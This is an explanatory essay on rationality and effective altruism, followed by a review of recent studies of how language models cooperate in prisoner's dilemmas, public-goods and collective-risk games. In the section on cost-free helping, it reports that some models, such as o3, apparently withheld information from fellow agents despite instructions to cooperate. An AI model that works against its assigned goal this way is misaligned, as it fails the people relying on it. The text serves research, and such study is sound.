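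Effective altruists try to find out how to help others the most and then do it, for example by giving to the charities that save the most lives per dollar. They are perhaps the people who most obviously combine rationality with concern for others. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky and Alexander argued about whether rationality helps people win, 28.6 per cent of respondents called themselves effective altruists. That share is far higher than in the general population, even after allowing for intelligence.

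*To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?*, a forum post, gives several reasons not to conclude that studying rationality made respondents altruistic. Some may have meant only that they were altruists and thought themselves effective. The rationality and effective altruism movements shared some early members, so each may have recruited from the other by accident. Both may also attract the same kind of person.

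Selection alone could produce a figure as high as this. Suppose one person in 100 is an effective altruist, reading the forum changes nobody's values, and effective altruists are 40 times as likely as other people to join. The forum will then have 40 effective altruists for every 99 other members, so they will make up about 29 per cent of the membership. Forty times is a lot, but both movements were small in 2013 and many people heard of one through the other.

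For example, the post's writer already thought as a young teenager that strangers mattered as much as friends, before knowing anything about cognitive biases. A friend recommended some essays about utilitarianism, which led the writer to the forum, and an interest in rationality grew out of the interest in altruism. Reading about rationality made the writer more convinced by the case for choosing charities by their expected results, but it didn't change the writer's altruistic goals.

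The post does suggest one way rationality might make some people more altruistic. We may be more biased when we think about distant strangers than about ourselves, because our minds evolved to look after us and those close to us. Correcting these biases would then help strangers more than it helped us. The writer guesses that if a whole population became more rational, the typical person would become only slightly more of an effective altruist, if at all, while people already inclined that way would change much more.

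One reader thought that rationality might push people in opposite directions. In Singer's example, you see a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save her, but you would ruin your clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that you should save her, and Singer argues that you should give money to save distant children for the same reason. Many people resist this with bad arguments, which let them keep their money and still think of themselves as caring. The reader suggested that someone who reasons well can't use those arguments, so she must either give more or admit that she cares less about other people than she had thought. Another reader replied that people who resist may only be trying to describe a principle they find hard to put into words. If the first reader is right, training in rationality could make some people more generous and others more openly selfish, with little effect on the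 average. The first reader also predicted that the vast majority of those who chose to give would have friends who were effective altruists. If so, their friends might have influenced them as much as their reasoning did.

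## Whether more capable language models cooperate more

It is hard to tell whether a person is generous because she reasons well or because of her friends and upbringing. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make some comparisons easier. A researcher can give the same prisoner's dilemma to dozens of models, repeat it hundreds of times with no memory carried over between games, and change one sentence of the instructions to see what difference it makes. She can also measure how well each model plans and check whether the better planners cooperate more.

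Language models don't give us a clean test of what rationality does to an agent. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, which includes sermons about sharing and textbook arguments for defecting. Developers then train them on examples of good answers, and usually go on to reward the kinds of answer they prefer. A model may therefore cooperate because of the text it learned from or how its developer trained it, and not because it worked out that cooperating was a good idea.

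*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the later training matters. It uses seven families of small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. In one game, each of three players could pay to benefit the other two. When players could see the previous 40 rounds, the versions that had only learned to predict text paid about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the fully trained versions.

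Some of the cooperation that disappeared in training may have been random choice rather than generosity, so its loss doesn't necessarily mean that training made the models selfish. The untrained versions paid about equally often whether the benefit to others was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, much as an agent tossing a coin would. Across the five games in which all players had the same role, the trained versions responded more to changes in the payoffs than the untrained versions did.

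### Similar skill and very different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. In each round, a model received the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far. It then chose between options with neutral names such as J and F, so it couldn't pick an option just because its name sounded nicer.

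The models were about equally good at the games that test skill. They scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, which means matching another player's choice when both benefit, and between 0.54 and 0.90 on strategic depth, which depends on thinking through what others will do. Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once.

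The table gives the cooperation rates of most of the models from the three largest developers in the study, with older models first.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
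| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's smaller models cooperated less with each generation, while Google's cooperated more. If capability alone made models more or less cooperative, both companies' models should have moved in the same direction. Among the larger models, however, GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

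Affonso reports that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. But a rough calculation from his averages suggests that the developer accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation between models, and much of that comes from Anthropic's four larger models. OpenAI's models, for example, ranged from almost never cooperating to cooperating half the time.

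Anthropic's larger models cooperated much more than its smaller ones, but they also had more cooperative opponents. Affonso tested the larger models only against scripted strategies, such as tit for tat, while the smaller ones also played each other. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated, and Haiku 69 per cent. Both cooperated only about 5 per cent of the time after a defection. If Haiku had faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's and reacted the same way, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for Opus, narrowing the gap from more than 30 points to about 17. This correction is rough, because Opus may have prompted some of its opponents' cooperation by cooperating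 first.

The trends among the smaller models are more reliable because those models all faced the same range of opponents and played each one five times. The larger models played each opponent only once per game. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and the 54,560 trials it reports for the part with the smaller models exceed its total for both parts.

The cooperation rate is also a crude measure because it combines ten games, including one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22 per cent) than after its opponent cooperated (14 per cent), which is hard to explain as either kindness or self-interest.

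### What models do in the last round

Affonso's models knew which round would be the last. In theory, selfish players who know this have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in any earlier round. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, whereas people usually do so in 10 to 20 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth and last. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent between the same two rounds.

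Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final value for the Claude models, while the Gemini models cooperate only when it can benefit them later. He also allows that the Claude models may not apply the reasoning about last rounds when deciding whether to cooperate, in which case their apparent niceness would be a lapse in reasoning.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, offer some help with this question. They had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Some partners used an extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described, and others used a generous one. Before the game, the models learned whether their partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round they saw a picture of the partner's face, which might show joy, regret or anger.

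The researchers first tested three older models that answer without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), then three newer models that can reason at length before answering (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Facing a generous partner in the last round, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the partner's expressions were friendly.

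The results for Claude are consistent. A model that cooperates in the last round with partners who have treated it well and defects against the rest could easily average 57 per cent cooperation against Affonso's mixture of opponents. The results for Gemini conflict, and the mixture of opponents can't explain why, because Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round against all of Affonso's opponents, including one that always cooperated. The most likely explanation is the prompt. Affonso's models chose between letters and knew nothing about their opponents, while de Melo and colleagues gave theirs a cover story and a partner with a reputation and a visible face. The two studies may also have used different versions of Gemini 3.

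De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the games they were playing. In the harmony game, cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, sometimes because they were copying a partner who had defected. The newer ones always cooperated. Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both passed this simple test of understanding payoffs but made opposite choices in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, which is what we should expect if the orthogonality thesis is right.

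GPT-5.2 wasn't simply maximizing its points either. In a long game, the best reply to an extortioner is to keep cooperating, but the newer models did so only 18 per cent of the time on average. They often explained their choices by mentioning tit for tat or the need to discourage exploitation. Retaliating makes sense against a partner who might change strategy, but the partners in these games never changed theirs.

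### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that models built to reason at length are worse at cooperating. They had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven copies shared one pool, a copy got back only about 23 per cent of each token it contributed, although the group as a whole gained.

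| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Share who contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models. Both o1 models contributed much less than the ordinary models. Groups of o1-mini earned about 40 tokens a round, the same as if nobody had contributed, while groups of GPT-4o earned 48.

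The three versions of o3-mini allow a better test, because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, but its groups were no better off. At high effort, it contributed at least 15 tokens in about two thirds of its decisions, but 5 or fewer in nearly a third. Its groups earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if every member had kept everything, presumably because they spent so much on punishing each other.

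Affonso's data include three similar comparisons. Two of them tested the same model with and without extended reasoning, which made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without it and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. In the third, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated somewhat more than its ordinary model, V3 (36.6 against 31.0 per cent), but the two models were also trained differently.

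The newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested weren't especially selfish either. They cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time, while the older models ranged from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5. With generous partners, the newer models cooperated 91 per cent of the time on average, and the older ones 74 per cent. OpenAI's newer model cooperated more than its older one, although Affonso found the opposite trend among OpenAI's smaller models.

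Differences between the games probably explain part of the disagreement. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the players new names in every round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour to a particular player. In the two-player games, a partner could respond to each defection in the next round. A selfish player with foresight would cooperate in many of these two-player games but would be tempted to free-ride in a group of seven, where only punishment might deter free-riding. The human experiments suggest something similar, since intelligence predicted cooperation mainly in repeated games where players could gain by cooperating.

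The models also differ, because developers have changed much more than the amount of reasoning since OpenAI released the o1 models in 2024. De Melo and colleagues point out that their newer models differed from the older ones in training data, size and safety training. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same model in both kinds of game and vary how much it reasons.

### When helping costs nothing

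*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a setting where, unlike with free-riding, an agent gains nothing by refusing to help. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task needed four pieces of information, which other agents usually held. Agents could ask for pieces and send them for free, and they kept a copy of any piece they sent. All of them had instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

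A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed and always answering requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent, but the more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. Across all eight models, general ability barely correlated with performance (0.16). With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible.

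The comparison between o3 and o3-mini also doesn't measure willingness to help. Yadav and colleagues reran the game with one half of the exchange automated.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

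When the system made all the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 and o3-mini did about equally badly. When the system answered requests for them, both did very well. The researchers conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information from each other.

This is a reasonable reading, but o3-mini's scores are puzzling. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, and it seems odd that a model unwilling to share would answer so many until the requests were automated. The automated system sent requests to every holder of every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have coped badly with so many. Yadav and colleagues have better evidence of deliberate withholding from the private notes the models wrote before acting, though such notes don't always reflect what produces a model's choices. Giving agents a small bonus for each truthful answer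 also helped the models that had been withholding.

If the models were withholding help on purpose, self-interest doesn't explain it, since refusing earned them nothing and was a poor way to achieve the goal in their instructions. An agent that cared about doing better than the others might refuse, but nobody had given these agents that goal. Greater instrumental rationality in pursuit of the stated goal would have made them more helpful.

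### Longer memories and grudges

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a little memory helped language models cooperate, but a lot often made them cooperate less. Some memory should help because players can't reward or punish conduct they have forgotten. The researchers ran seven freely available models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see. They told the models that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another, and instructed them to maximize their long-term rewards.

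In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the players could see more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see the last two rounds, and in 21 per cent when it could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or higher however many past rounds the players could see.

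The researchers suggest that an occasional defection leads to retaliation, and that a long record still includes both many rounds after a short one would have dropped them. When they replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length that showed everyone cooperating, cooperation largely recovered. The content of the record therefore mattered more than its length.

These players seem to have been too focused on the past to pursue their own interests well. They weren't shrewdly selfish, since the game was almost certain to continue and they had a lot of future cooperation to lose. In a game about trust, one model's total reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19 as its memory grew.

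Reasoning had mixed effects. When the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, longer memories often reduced cooperation less. But the researchers also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from a game about contributing to a common pool. After this training, its cooperation with a memory of 80 rounds rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend on whether the model reasons about past harms or future benefits. The training may also have simply taught the model to cooperate, since 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative choice.

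Developers' usual training can make models' cooperation fall more when they see a longer record of past rounds. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues found that showing players 40 rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in models that had only learned to predict text, and by about 11 points in fully trained ones. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may behave differently.

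### Cooperation that helps nobody

A model that cooperates very often may not be responding to other players. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 29 per cent when their partners kept changing, which makes sense because a stranger is less likely to return a favour. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent).

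People's contributions to a common pool also tend to fall over several rounds, as they tire of subsidizing free-riders. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell for only one of 11 models. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount at both points.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such contributions come from concern for others. Its models include some of the newest in any of these experiments, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers chose models that companies might run in large numbers, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

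Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units towards a joint target of 120, or 20 per player. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left. If the catastrophe is certain, players keep 20 units each when they all contribute an equal share, and nothing when nobody contributes. If the risk is only 10 per cent, players who all contribute nothing keep 36 units each on average, so meeting the target leaves the group poorer, and if there is no risk, contributing has no benefit at all.

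When six copies of the same model played together, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the five, still contributed heavily when there was no risk. The researchers then added an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered to it. The table shows how many of its 40 units the average player contributed when the wording was otherwise neutral.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
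|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish instruction almost eliminated pointless contributions by Claude Haiku and Gemini, but both models still contributed an equal share when the risk was 10 per cent. An extremely risk-averse player might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

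In separate questions, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average at a given risk. But their contributions in the game hardly changed with the risk. Without the selfish instruction, they may have defaulted to dividing the target by six.

Habit can also make a group fail when it is close to succeeding. In most games, copies of Qwen3-235B paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then nearly all paid nothing in the tenth. Their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, and every group that missed would have reached it if the players had repeated their previous move. Qwen skipped the last payment just as often when the group needed the money as when the others had already paid enough, which is when a selfish player might skip it.
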